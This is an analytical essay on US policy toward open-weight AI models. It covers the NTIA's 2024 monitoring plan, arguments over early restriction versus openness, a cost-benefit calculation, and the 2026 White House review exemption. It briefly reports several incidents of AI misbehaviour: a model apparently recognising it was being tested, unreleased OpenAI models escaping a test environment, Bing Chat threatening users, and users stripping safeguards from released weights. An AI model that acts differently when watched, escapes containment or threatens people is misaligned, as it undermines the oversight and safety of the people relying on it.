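|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
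| Weeks | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Days | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 |

Response 1 is missing from the last column because attackers there, such as intelligence agencies, have their own tools. Response 2 is missing from the bottom row because repairs there are already fast. If a professional team can break into systems that take weeks to repair, officials would work on speeding up repairs. If they cut the time to days, the case would move to 0.

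Open weights make the columns hard to separate. Tse and colleagues pointed out that ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards. A model that only a professional team could turn into a hacking tool might therefore belong in the ordinary user's column soon after its release. An agency would have to score an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that someone is likely to share.

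A better model could also increase both risks and benefits by helping less skilled people carry out attacks and helping defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them.

### Gaps in the design

The NTIA addressed its recommendations to "the federal government" and did not name an agency to maintain the portfolio. Its clearest assignment was for the US AI Safety Institute to do testing that the institute already planned. In the template, the agency "responsible for managing the risk scenario" chooses among the responses and may or may not recommend one. The NTIA did not identify that agency or say who would receive the agency's recommendation and make the final decision.

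In the framework of Tse and colleagues, by contrast, the developer decides before each release. It releases a green model in full, releases a yellow one only in stages or to selected users, and does not release a red one until it has re-evaluated the model. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This arrangement makes clear who decides, but the company that wants to release the model also assesses how dangerous it is.

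The NTIA's plan had no budget or schedule. The agency expected monitoring to require "significant investment" but gave no figure. It listed plans with "timelines for reevaluation" among the ways to handle deep uncertainty, but set no date for reviewing its own plan and no deadline for the first portfolio.

There were no numerical thresholds. The levels in the template are categories, which officials can apply only after settling further questions. For example, if twenty hobbyists try a task with a model's help and two succeed, officials must decide whether the model has enabled hobbyists. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues observed that thresholds specific to open-weight models still did not exist. They argued that these should be lower than the thresholds for closed models, because a developer who has published the weights can no longer control who uses them.

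The grid also lacks a place for three things that the agency had called important:

The grid's levels describe what people can do with AI, but not the marginal risk, which depends on how much AI adds to what they could do without it. If someone with a master's degree could make a weapon using only a search engine, the grid would still suggest restricting models. Experts could correct for this when judging how much help a model added, but the grid doesn't require it. One advantage of measuring the total is that the grid would register a series of releases that together brought a weapon within a hobbyist's reach, even if each had added little.

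The NTIA wanted evaluators to test both open and closed models, but did not say which models' results should determine the government's response. If officials go by the best closed model, they can act before open-weight models catch up. If they wait for an open-weight model to reach the same level, a restriction will come too late for that model and can only limit later ones.

The agency wanted officials to consider benefits both when they set thresholds and when they decided whether to intervene. The grid has no axis for benefits, so two models in the same cell would face the same list of responses even if one was also valuable for vaccine research. Officials could allow for a model's benefits by restricting the materials and not the model, but only in cells that contain response 2.

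Another weakness is that the NTIA illustrated its method with weapons, where it had found that existing models gave no added help. In 2024 it had also found clear added harm from open-weight models in sexual abuse imagery, so officials already had evidence to put in a grid for that risk. The agency never showed what the method would recommend for a harm that was already happening.

The NTIA could answer some of these objections, because it had presented the template as a demonstration of how officials might reach a decision and said it did not intend to suggest particular thresholds or responses. Subject-matter experts were to maintain the real risk cases. The NTIA also noted that several other agencies were already monitoring AI risks in their fields with their own techniques, and advised deferring to them.

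The NTIA specialises in telecommunications and is poorly placed to decide how much chemistry a hobbyist knows, so it had good reason not to set the thresholds. It had less reason to leave out who was responsible for the monitoring and when it would happen, since settling those points takes no knowledge of weapons. The report went to the President, who could have assigned each risk to a department and set a date for the first results, but the NTIA did not ask him to. The programme therefore depended on agencies taking up the work without being specifically told to.

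## The case for restricting before the evidence arrives

Even if every agency had done its share of the monitoring, the evidence could have arrived too late, as the NTIA conceded. For this reason, people who favour earlier restrictions want the government to be able to stop some releases before anyone has shown that the models would do harm.

### Why the evidence may come too late

Wrongly allowing a release is harder to undo than wrongly blocking one. If the government lifts a mistaken ban after a year, the public has lost a year's use of the model, but copies of a released model stay in circulation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that corrected versions do little to help, because anyone who wants to exploit a flaw has a reason to keep the old version.

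A model's abilities can also grow after its release, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, pointed out in its comment to the NTIA. MIRI (2024) wrote that no method could reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule out dangerous ones afterwards. New ways of prompting a model, connecting it to other software or fine-tuning it can bring out abilities that its developer never saw, and publishing the weights lets many more people try these methods.

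The biological model Evo shows how little a developer's own caution may achieve. For safety, its creators left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) out of the training data. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) pointed out that anyone who had the data could put them back for a fraction of the original cost. Someone had already done something similar, fine-tuning Evo on the shells of a human virus within a month. That virus isn't known to cause disease, and gene therapies use its shell to carry DNA into cells, so the case shows only that the precaution was easy to undo.

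Testing before release would catch some dangers, but MIRI doubted that it could catch enough. To trust a test, a developer must know that it brought out everything the model can do, that its tasks resemble the real danger, and that the list of dangers is complete. MIRI thought nobody could yet establish any of these. It also noted that Claude 3 Opus, a closed model Anthropic released that month, had shown signs of recognising a test. Test results are unreliable if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

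Supporters of openness often reply that publishing software has made it safer, because more people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues accepted this for most software but expected the open release of highly capable models to favour attackers. Finding and repairing a fault in a model takes much time and computing power, the repair may not work well, and companies that have built products on the model may never install it. Kapoor and colleagues had been more optimistic about defenders, but they were discussing flaws in ordinary programs, which AI could help to find and programmers can patch. The two views are compatible if models help people repair software but are hard to repair themselves.

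A good safety record may not be strong evidence about future models either. The Johns Hopkins center called the biological abilities of existing open models a "poor proxy" for those of future models. OpenAI ran one of the small studies that had found no significant gain in planning an attack, but the experts who used GPT-4 in that study still scored somewhat better on all five measures. The center took this as a sign that later models might help. Laboratory skill might also become less of an obstacle, since researchers could already rent remote access to automated laboratories, and language models had directed robots through laboratory tasks. The center wanted the government to plan for such models "rather than wait" for them.

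### How far the early critics went

None of these groups asked for a ban on all open-weight models. Seger and colleagues wrote that some highly capable models would be too risky to release "at least initially", but might become safe to release once society had better defences. They added in a footnote that they were not claiming that existing models were too risky or that the next generation would be.

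The Johns Hopkins center was concerned about AI that could help someone start a pandemic, such as by recreating an extinct virus. It suggested that the Commerce Department consider narrow export controls on models with such abilities. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of its report, the NTIA quoted the center's clarification that it wanted officials to have these controls ready but not impose them yet. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better monitoring and forecasting, and for the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

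MIRI took the strictest position, arguing that a developer should publish weights only if it was confident they would not cause significant harm. But it too thought existing models probably posed no catastrophic risk, and it saw their value to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open.

So these groups mostly agreed with the NTIA about the models of early 2024, and the Johns Hopkins proposal to prepare controls for later use was close to the agency's own plan. They disagreed with the agency about what to do when a developer is ready to publish a much more capable model and nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

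### Who has to prove what

The NTIA's test for intervening is whether added risks substantially outweigh added benefits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* described this as "a relatively high standard". MIRI would instead place the burden of proof on the developer.

When evidence is scarce, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. MIRI says nobody can rule out dangerous abilities in a model, so its rule would in practice prohibit every sufficiently powerful release until the science of testing improves. The NTIA's rule could instead permit dangerous releases, because proof of danger may come too late.

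*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined the wider campaign for a high standard of proof. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to leave existing regulation alone until they understood AI's marginal risks. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, who had helped develop the marginal-risk framework with Kapoor, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers made strong commitments.

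Casper and colleagues objected that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers can also score a model on a benchmark much more easily than they can measure its effects on society. And a new kind of accident leaves no record until it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and Casper and colleagues cited that record as one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

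They also compared the campaign with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. To show the similarity, they printed unlabelled quotations from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The comparison is a fair warning that calls for more research can serve an industry's interests. But it draws on cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and someone who rightly doubted an exaggerated danger would have used much the same words.

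Casper and colleagues based their remedy on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accepted that poor understanding of the risks can justify postponing substantive rules, but not process rules, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden. They listed fifteen goals for process regulation, including registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully met one of the fifteen by February 2025, by having a government AI institute.

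This argument is an objection to letting companies decide what evidence to collect. It doesn't support banning the publication of weights before the evidence arrives, because such a ban is a substantive rule. The NTIA partly agreed with the objection, since it wanted the government to compel audits "if appropriate", but Casper and colleagues would make such requirements the first step.

The two sides also disagreed about which choice would produce more evidence. The NTIA argued that a ban would deprive researchers of models to study. Kembery and colleagues pointed out that officials know less about who is using a model, and for what, after its release, which makes it harder to judge what malicious people can do. Both claims can be true. Monitoring needs evidence of what a model can do, which public weights help researchers find, and evidence of what people try to do with it, which a company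 can get from the records of its own service.

### Testing first, or releasing in stages

Many people who want precautions would accept something milder than a ban, usually a test before release. Seger and colleagues wanted these tests to include fine-tuning. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.0's safety filter as an example of a weak precaution. It was so easy to disable that the model's developer, Stability AI, later removed inappropriate images from the training data instead.

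Another possibility is staged release. Anthony Barrett, one of the commenters whom the NTIA quoted, proposed that developers first offer a model through a controlled service. They would publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged after enough time and they were confident enough that they could control the risks. But people would use the service with the model's safeguards on, so a few months without substantial harm would reveal little about the versions with safeguards removed that follow a release, unless the developer also tested those.

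Some alternatives to a public release would keep part of its value. Seger and colleagues suggested giving the weights to vetted recipients, recording who they are and putting a unique fingerprint in each copy to help trace leaks. Kembery and colleagues recommended letting customers fine-tune models through an API, since the company can switch off access. Developers can take such precautions voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to CFG, which complained that such decisions still rested entirely on the developer's judgement. Seger and colleagues thought governments would have to enforce testing when the stakes were high. Only regulation can stop a release before it causes harm, though courts can hold the developer liable afterwards.

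By 2026 at least one leading developer supported mandatory testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reported that Anthropic wanted compulsory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Seger and colleagues had warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain commercial advantage. Applying the same rules to open and closed models reduces that concern but doesn't remove it, because a company can still correct a closed model after release and so has less to lose from an imperfect test.

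*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, also called for mandatory assessment before release. The 2026 US review, by contrast, is voluntary and gives the government up to 30 days with a model, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise rejected a simple choice between open and closed models.

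People who are alarmed about AI in general don't necessarily support restricting open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) called for a halt to developing the most advanced models but argued that this did not require a ban on open weights. The author reasoned that the greatest danger comes from AI that improves itself, and that open-weight models could not yet do this. The author disclosed working for a company that serves open-weight models.

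### A small calculation

The choice between restricting now and monitoring first depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a coming release enables a serious harm;
- *H*, the size of that harm in dollars, counting only what the release adds;
- *d*, the chance that monitoring would warn the government in time to restrict the release;
- *e*, the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent;
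- *C*, the cost of restricting now, including lost research and business.

If the government restricts now, it pays *C* and still suffers whatever harm the restriction fails to prevent. Its expected loss is *C* + *p* × *H* × (1 − *e*). If it monitors, it prevents the share *e* only when the warning comes in time, so its expected loss is *p* × *H* × (1 − *d* × *e*). Subtracting one from the other shows that early restriction is better when

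*e* × *p* × *H* × (1 − *d*) > *C*.

The left side of the formula is the harm that an early restriction would prevent and monitoring would miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 2%, *H* is $500 billion and *C* is $5 billion. The expected harm is then $10 billion. The table gives the left side in billions of dollars, and early restriction is worthwhile where the figure is above 5.

| Share of harm a restriction prevents (*e*) | *d* = 0% | *d* = 25% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 75% |
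|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If a restriction would prevent all the harm, it is the better choice whenever the chance of a timely warning is below 50%. If it would prevent only half, it is never the better choice, because even when monitoring is useless, the government would spend $5 billion to avoid an expected $5 billion of harm.

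The fact that nobody can take back a release therefore doesn't justify restricting early on its own. It makes a late warning worth little, but the case also requires that monitoring often fails and that a restriction works. Two people could agree that a model might cause a $500 billion disaster and still reasonably disagree about banning its release. A low *e* also weakens the NTIA's plan, because a later restriction would prevent little harm even if the warning came in time.

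The real values are disputed. On *d*, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. On *e*, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

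The hardest number to estimate is *p*. If it were 1%, early restriction would never win in this example, even if the ban worked perfectly. If it were 4%, a ban that prevented only half the harm would win whenever *d* was below 50%. Casper and colleagues quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because no past data exist to check them against. If the same is true of open-weight models, the calculation can't settle the argument, though it still shows which facts would matter.

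The formula also leaves out several things:

- **Attitudes to disaster.** A 0.02% chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe has the same expected cost as the example, but many people would pay more to avoid it. MIRI also objected to developers imposing extreme risks on a public that had not consented, which is a question of rights as well as cost.
- **Repeated decisions.** The example covers one release. A lasting ban would cost more each year, but the government could also end it when it learned more.
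- **Learning.** The formula gives early and late restrictions the same *e*. Officials who have studied the problem might write a better rule. If an early rule would prevent 60% of the harm and a later one all of it, early restriction would win only if *d* were below 10%.
- **The cost of monitoring and of acting later.** If a later restriction also cost $5 billion, the government would pay for it only when the model was dangerous and the warning came, which adds at most $0.1 billion to the expected cost. False alarms would add more.

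The same arithmetic helps explain the appeal of testing. Suppose that a mandatory test costs $0.5 billion, including the cost of delaying harmless models, and catches 60% of dangerous ones. If *e* and *d* are both 50%, the test avoids an expected $1.5 billion of harm, three times its cost. A ban would avoid $2.5 billion but cost $5 billion. Testing loses its advantage if the tests catch very little, as MIRI feared, or if the government can't stop a model that fails.

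### The NTIA's replies

The NTIA's objections to restricting early amount to saying that *C* is higher and *e* lower than the supporters of restriction assume.

The agency expected restrictions to slow research, including AI safety research, and to drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. One commenter said that researchers with the weights of Mistral 7B had cut the computing power needed to fine-tune it by a factor of ten. Reducing the computing power needed helps small companies, but it also helps people who want to remove safeguards. Kembery and colleagues added that if today's models are fairly safe and future ones are not, the present may be a critical time for safety research.

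Seger and colleagues thought that developers could give researchers special access to closed models instead of releasing the weights. They admitted that a company might favour researchers who suited its interests, and suggested that an independent body decide who gets access. How much a restriction hinders research therefore depends partly on whether such a body exists when the restriction begins.

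The NTIA also warned that a badly drawn rule could miss important risks, as the order's size requirement had done with image generators. Casper and colleagues accepted crude thresholds based on computing power or cost for process rules, because the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork. They agreed that a rule preventing companies from deploying a model would need a careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials could change over time.

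The agency's final objection was that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar restrictions. This has become harder to answer because Hedlin reported in September 2026 that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. An American restriction could still help while an American model had a dangerous ability that no foreign open-weight model had, but only until one caught up. The sooner that happened, the less time defenders would have to prepare and the smaller *e* would be.

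## The case for promoting openness without a standing threat of restriction

Some people favour an option that the NTIA considered and rejected, in which the government leaves releases to the market or encourages them. They argue that if users can download a Chinese model in place of an American one that the government has blocked, keeping restrictions in reserve may discourage American developers and do little for safety.

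The NTIA cited a precedent for this option, a 1997 Clinton administration paper on internet commerce that urged governments to encourage industry self-regulation "wherever appropriate". The agency accepted that a hands-off policy would burden developers least. It would rely on industry and researchers to find and reduce the risks, and the agency noted that several companies had already published frameworks for doing so. But its examples were OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to closed models, so their frameworks are weak evidence that companies releasing weights would police themselves.

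Many of the 2024 comments on this side argued against a ban, which is a narrower position than opposing a standing threat of restriction. Databricks, a data company, told the agency that the biggest risks it saw would come from a ban, such as losses to science, competition and transparency. Someone could agree with Databricks and still want the government to monitor the models, as Mozilla did.

Supporters made a broader case in July 2026 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It started with 25 signatories, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including the Linux Foundation, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and developers of open-weight models such as Meta and Mistral. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had joined, though both offer mostly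 closed models, and that Anthropic had not. Some signatories would profit from open weights whoever made them, since Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers.

### Power, security and research

Supporters of openness worry that a few companies will control a technology everyone needs. Hrant Kostanyan, who leads AI governance at the open-weight developer Reflection, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs. That figure probably overstates the concentration, because businesses that run open-weight models on their own computers may not buy API access. Still, many businesses depend on a supplier that could raise its prices or withdraw a model.

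Closed AI services can endanger some users. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, described a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a closed service, its owner can read her questions, and a government can demand the records. Closed services also usually require a credit card, which excludes people without access to banking. Gladstein conceded that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the AI agents activists need. As stronger models fit on personal devices, activists should benefit more, but more people will also be able to misuse the models in private. Restricting future models wouldn't take away the ones activists already have.

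The letter's signatories made a similar argument about security. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, one fault affects everyone. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, had told the NTIA that open weights let many more people work on safety than the few employed at the large companies.

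These are good reasons to want strong open-weight models to exist, but weaker reasons to publish each new model as soon as it is ready, because a public release gives attackers and defenders access on the same day. To help defenders, a developer could give them the model some weeks earlier, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. A rule requiring such a delay would restrict releases, though only briefly.

### What the threat of restriction might cost

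One argument is that a standing threat of restriction discourages investment. A company has to pay to train a model before it knows what the model can do, and it may lose that money if the government can block the release of a dangerous model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $100 million to train and that publishing its weights would bring in $130 million from hosting, support and customised versions. With no threat of restriction, the expected profit is $30 million. If there is a 10% chance that the government blocks the release and the company earns nothing, the expected profit falls to $17 million, and it reaches zero when the chance is about 23%. But the NTIA's milder restriction would let the company sell the model as a hosted service. If that would earn $80 million, a 10% chance of restriction lowers the expected profit only to $25 million, and the project remains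 profitable until the chance reaches 60%.

The threat of restriction therefore matters most to companies that have no hosted service to fall back on. It also gives every company a reason to keep its weights private from the start, since closed models don't face it.

A clear threshold would make a standing threat of restriction less harmful, because a company could test a partly trained model to see how close it was to the limit. The NTIA set no numerical thresholds, so its threat was harder to plan for than it needed to be. The 2026 letter's signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, but they did not estimate how much investment was at stake.

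Dropping the NTIA's plan wouldn't remove the threat of restriction, since Congress could still pass a law after a disaster. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), read an open letter as an attempt to counter any instinct in the government to ban or limit open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had endorsed these models a year earlier. Companies evidently still thought a restriction was possible, even without a published list of indicators that could lead to one.

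### Punishing misuse instead

Fraud, breaking into computers and making biological weapons are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses. On this view, the government should enforce those laws rather than restrict the tools. The letter's signatories came close to this position when they asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They also wanted targeted legal measures against companies that unlawfully use distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to copy closed models, but no sweeping limits on the technique.

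Punishment works best when the police can find the culprit and the damage is limited, so it suits most fraud reasonably well. It would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, and no punishment could make up for a pandemic. The privacy that protects Gladstein's dissident also makes criminals harder to trace.

The signatories' standard also leaves no role for the NTIA's leading indicators. If the government must wait for a demonstrated harm, it can't stop a release based on a warning from tests of a closed model.

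### Leaving the market to China

The argument about China has become more prominent since 2024. The NTIA worried then that rival states would build on American open-weight models, and the concern now is that Americans and their allies will build on Chinese ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the United States, having bet on leading closed models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compared China's approach to that of the telecommunications company Huawei, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and profits from the resulting dependence. Hedlin wanted the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that China would otherwise control the global ecosystem.

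This argument is strong against a broad ban but weaker against the NTIA's plan. Under the agency's definition of marginal risk, an American model that is no more capable than a Chinese one already available for download adds little danger, so officials would have little reason to block it. The plan would mainly affect an American open-weight model that was more capable than all others. Blocking that model could still do harm, since it is the one most likely to win users back from Chinese developers.

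The absence of restrictions also does not guarantee American success. Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models while American companies were free to publish theirs. Subsidies, or the cheaper computing power for start-ups that the letter's signatories requested, might help American developers more than a promise never to restrict open weights.

### The defence of the 2026 exemption

In August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary review of new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework covered only closed frontier models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that nothing in it was to be read as restricting open models after their release.

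Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls the model, its safeguards, the computers it runs on and the date customers get access, so reviewers can examine one product under controlled conditions. Users change an open-weight model after publication by fine-tuning it, compressing it and connecting it to other software. Oktenli argued that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give the model "a misleading government-approved glow". He added that large companies could absorb the costs of compulsory tests but smaller American developers could not, and that China would gain if American releases became slower and less predictable.

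Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the review was a way for companies to cooperate with the US government before release, and was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Chinese laboratories have much less reason to want the government's goodwill than American companies that sell to it.

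Before an open model is published, there is only one version, and its developer controls it just as a closed developer would. Testing it then is especially useful because nobody can recall the model after publication. Oktenli is right that nobody can test the thousands of variants that follow.

Whether the result becomes obsolete depends on what the testers measure. A finding that the model refuses dangerous requests may be out of date within a day, since users can remove the refusals. A finding about what the model can do without refusals should last longer, because most variants inherit their abilities from the original, though it would miss abilities that users add later with new data, as happened with Evo. Testers could answer much of Oktenli's objection by fine-tuning the model themselves and publishing an expiry date with the result.

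The worry about cost also fits the actual framework poorly. Oktenli was arguing against mandatory testing and "months of legal and compliance costs", while the review was voluntary and lasted at most 30 days. Axios' sources also expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside it. Still, a voluntary process can become hard to refuse. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that some industry representatives thought it risky to release a model without the review, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) described the system as de facto licensing. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source laboratories feared such frameworks would shape the market.

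Oktenli also pointed out that the alarming incidents of that summer involved closed models. OpenAI had disclosed that unreleased models, running with weaker refusals on hacking, escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. These incidents show that closed developers need better containment, not that open-weight models are safer. OpenAI's models escaped by accident, and anyone could deliberately weaken the refusals of an equally capable open-weight model.

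Oktenli proposed testing high-risk deployments, including the tools and permissions given to the model, instead of reviewing models before release. A bank that gives an AI agent access to customers' accounts should test the whole system, but criminals won't submit their systems for testing.

Hoefer's point is harder to dispute, since the White House can't make a Chinese company cooperate before a release. But once the weights are out, government testers can download them like anyone else. Testing them would at least tell officials what Americans and their adversaries now have, and the exemption is no reason to skip it.

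### "Not now" and "not at all"

Oktenli's article concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny" and recommends that officials publish the kinds of capability that would attract their interest. Scrutiny is milder than restriction, but this is close to what the NTIA meant by a leading indicator. The article's defence is therefore more qualified than its title implies.

Officials told industry representatives that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the level of the leading models. The exemption and the NTIA's recommendation both left open the possibility of later restrictions, which someone opposed to any restriction would reject whatever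 the models could do.

| | NTIA's plan (2024) | Openness without triggers | The exemption, as reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights now? | No | No | No |
| What do officials watch? | Chosen indicators for each risk, including tests of closed models | Nothing in particular; researchers, companies and courts deal with harms | Closed models that developers submit voluntarily |
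| What could change the policy? | An indicator crosses its threshold, and risks substantially outweigh benefits | Proof of serious harm, and then probably a new law | Open-weight models reach a level that officials haven't publicly defined |
| What happens then? | Officials choose from responses prepared in advance | Nobody has prepared a response | Voluntary review before release |

The unpublished framework had some disadvantages of both other positions, since developers knew that a trigger for restrictions might be set but not where. Even opponents of regulation disliked this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which had argued to the NTIA that publishing weights is a form of speech, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works.

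### Whether a hands-off government could see risks develop

The NTIA objected to the hands-off option mainly because it would limit the government's ability to understand new risks and prepare for them. Promoting openness might also worsen the risks and increase government spending on defences such as cybersecurity.

One reply is that openness itself supplies the information. The agency made this point in support of its own plan, which would draw on the research that "an open environment fosters". But such research doesn't show how people use the models in private, or what the leading closed models will make possible a few months later. Independent researchers also choose their own subjects, and few have the classified knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk.

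Another reply is that companies share more when they have less to fear. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that month that the framework should stay flexible so that industry and government would exchange information. He added that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). A company that expects its own test results to justify a ban does have a reason to test less or keep quiet. The NTIA's answer was to compel audits where necessary. Rapid change, however, is a better argument against fixed rules than against monitoring, because officials whose information goes out of date quickly need to collect it more often.

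A government could also monitor open-weight models without committing to whether or when it would restrict them. That would answer the NTIA's objection and remove part of the threat to investors. But officials would have to decide what counts as too dangerous only after finding something alarming, with the developer waiting to publish and little time to consider the benefits. Thresholds agreed in advance can protect developers in that situation, because they also establish when the evidence is too weak to act on.

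## What became of the monitoring, 2024 to 2026

The NTIA hadn't named an agency to run its programme, so officials who already had a reason to test AI models did the monitoring. Most of them worked at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In 2025 the new administration kept the institute under a new name but revoked the executive order that had led to the NTIA's report.

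### The AI Safety Institute's first agreements

On 26 July 2024, four days before the NTIA's report appeared, the institute published draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The voluntary guidance advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk before release, protect the weights from theft and keep looking for misuse afterwards. A second draft, published in January 2025, asked developers to judge misuse by its marginal risk and added advice for those who publish weights. This brought the NTIA's central idea into the government's technical guidance within six months of the report. But the guidance covered how companies should manage their own models and gave officials no indicators to track.

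The institute came closer to the NTIA's plan on 29 August 2024, when it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. With its British counterpart, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December. The tests covered biology, hacking and software engineering. Both models were closed, so for a few months the government was collecting roughly the kind of evidence the NTIA wanted. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the institute didn't say what results would lead to restrictions.

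In November the institute also began chairing a taskforce on AI and national security, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other agencies. The taskforce could have maintained the NTIA's portfolio of risks, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### The end of Biden's order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. When he signed a new AI order sixteen months later, the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) mentioned the revocation and called the new order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI down.

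The revocation of Biden's order didn't withdraw the NTIA's report, and no official seems to have rejected the report's reasoning, but it removed things the monitoring plan relied on. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to report regularly under section 4.2(a) of the order, and the revocation removed the basis for that rule. The term "dual-use foundation model" also no longer served a purpose, since the order had supplied both its definition and the reasons for using it.

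On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess the AI systems of rival countries, a task the NTIA had barely considered. Because the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, this work soon made CAISI the government's main public tester of open-weight models.

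### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is almost entirely favourable to open-weight models. It describes them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and as a geopolitical asset if the world builds on American ones. It leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer and says the government should create a supportive environment, for instance by improving access to computing power.

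The NTIA got the task of bringing interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-source and open-weight models. This was consistent with its report, which had recommended both promoting openness and monitoring risks, but the task did not include monitoring.

The plan gave most of the monitoring work to CAISI. It asked CAISI to evaluate leading models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, to look for security weaknesses in rival countries' systems, and to publish, where appropriate, assessments of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. It also called for recruiting AI researchers to several agencies. Nothing in the plan connected this work to its support for open weights. If CAISI found an alarming capability in a closed model, no official was responsible for asking whether the government should still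 encourage companies to publish weights with the same capability.

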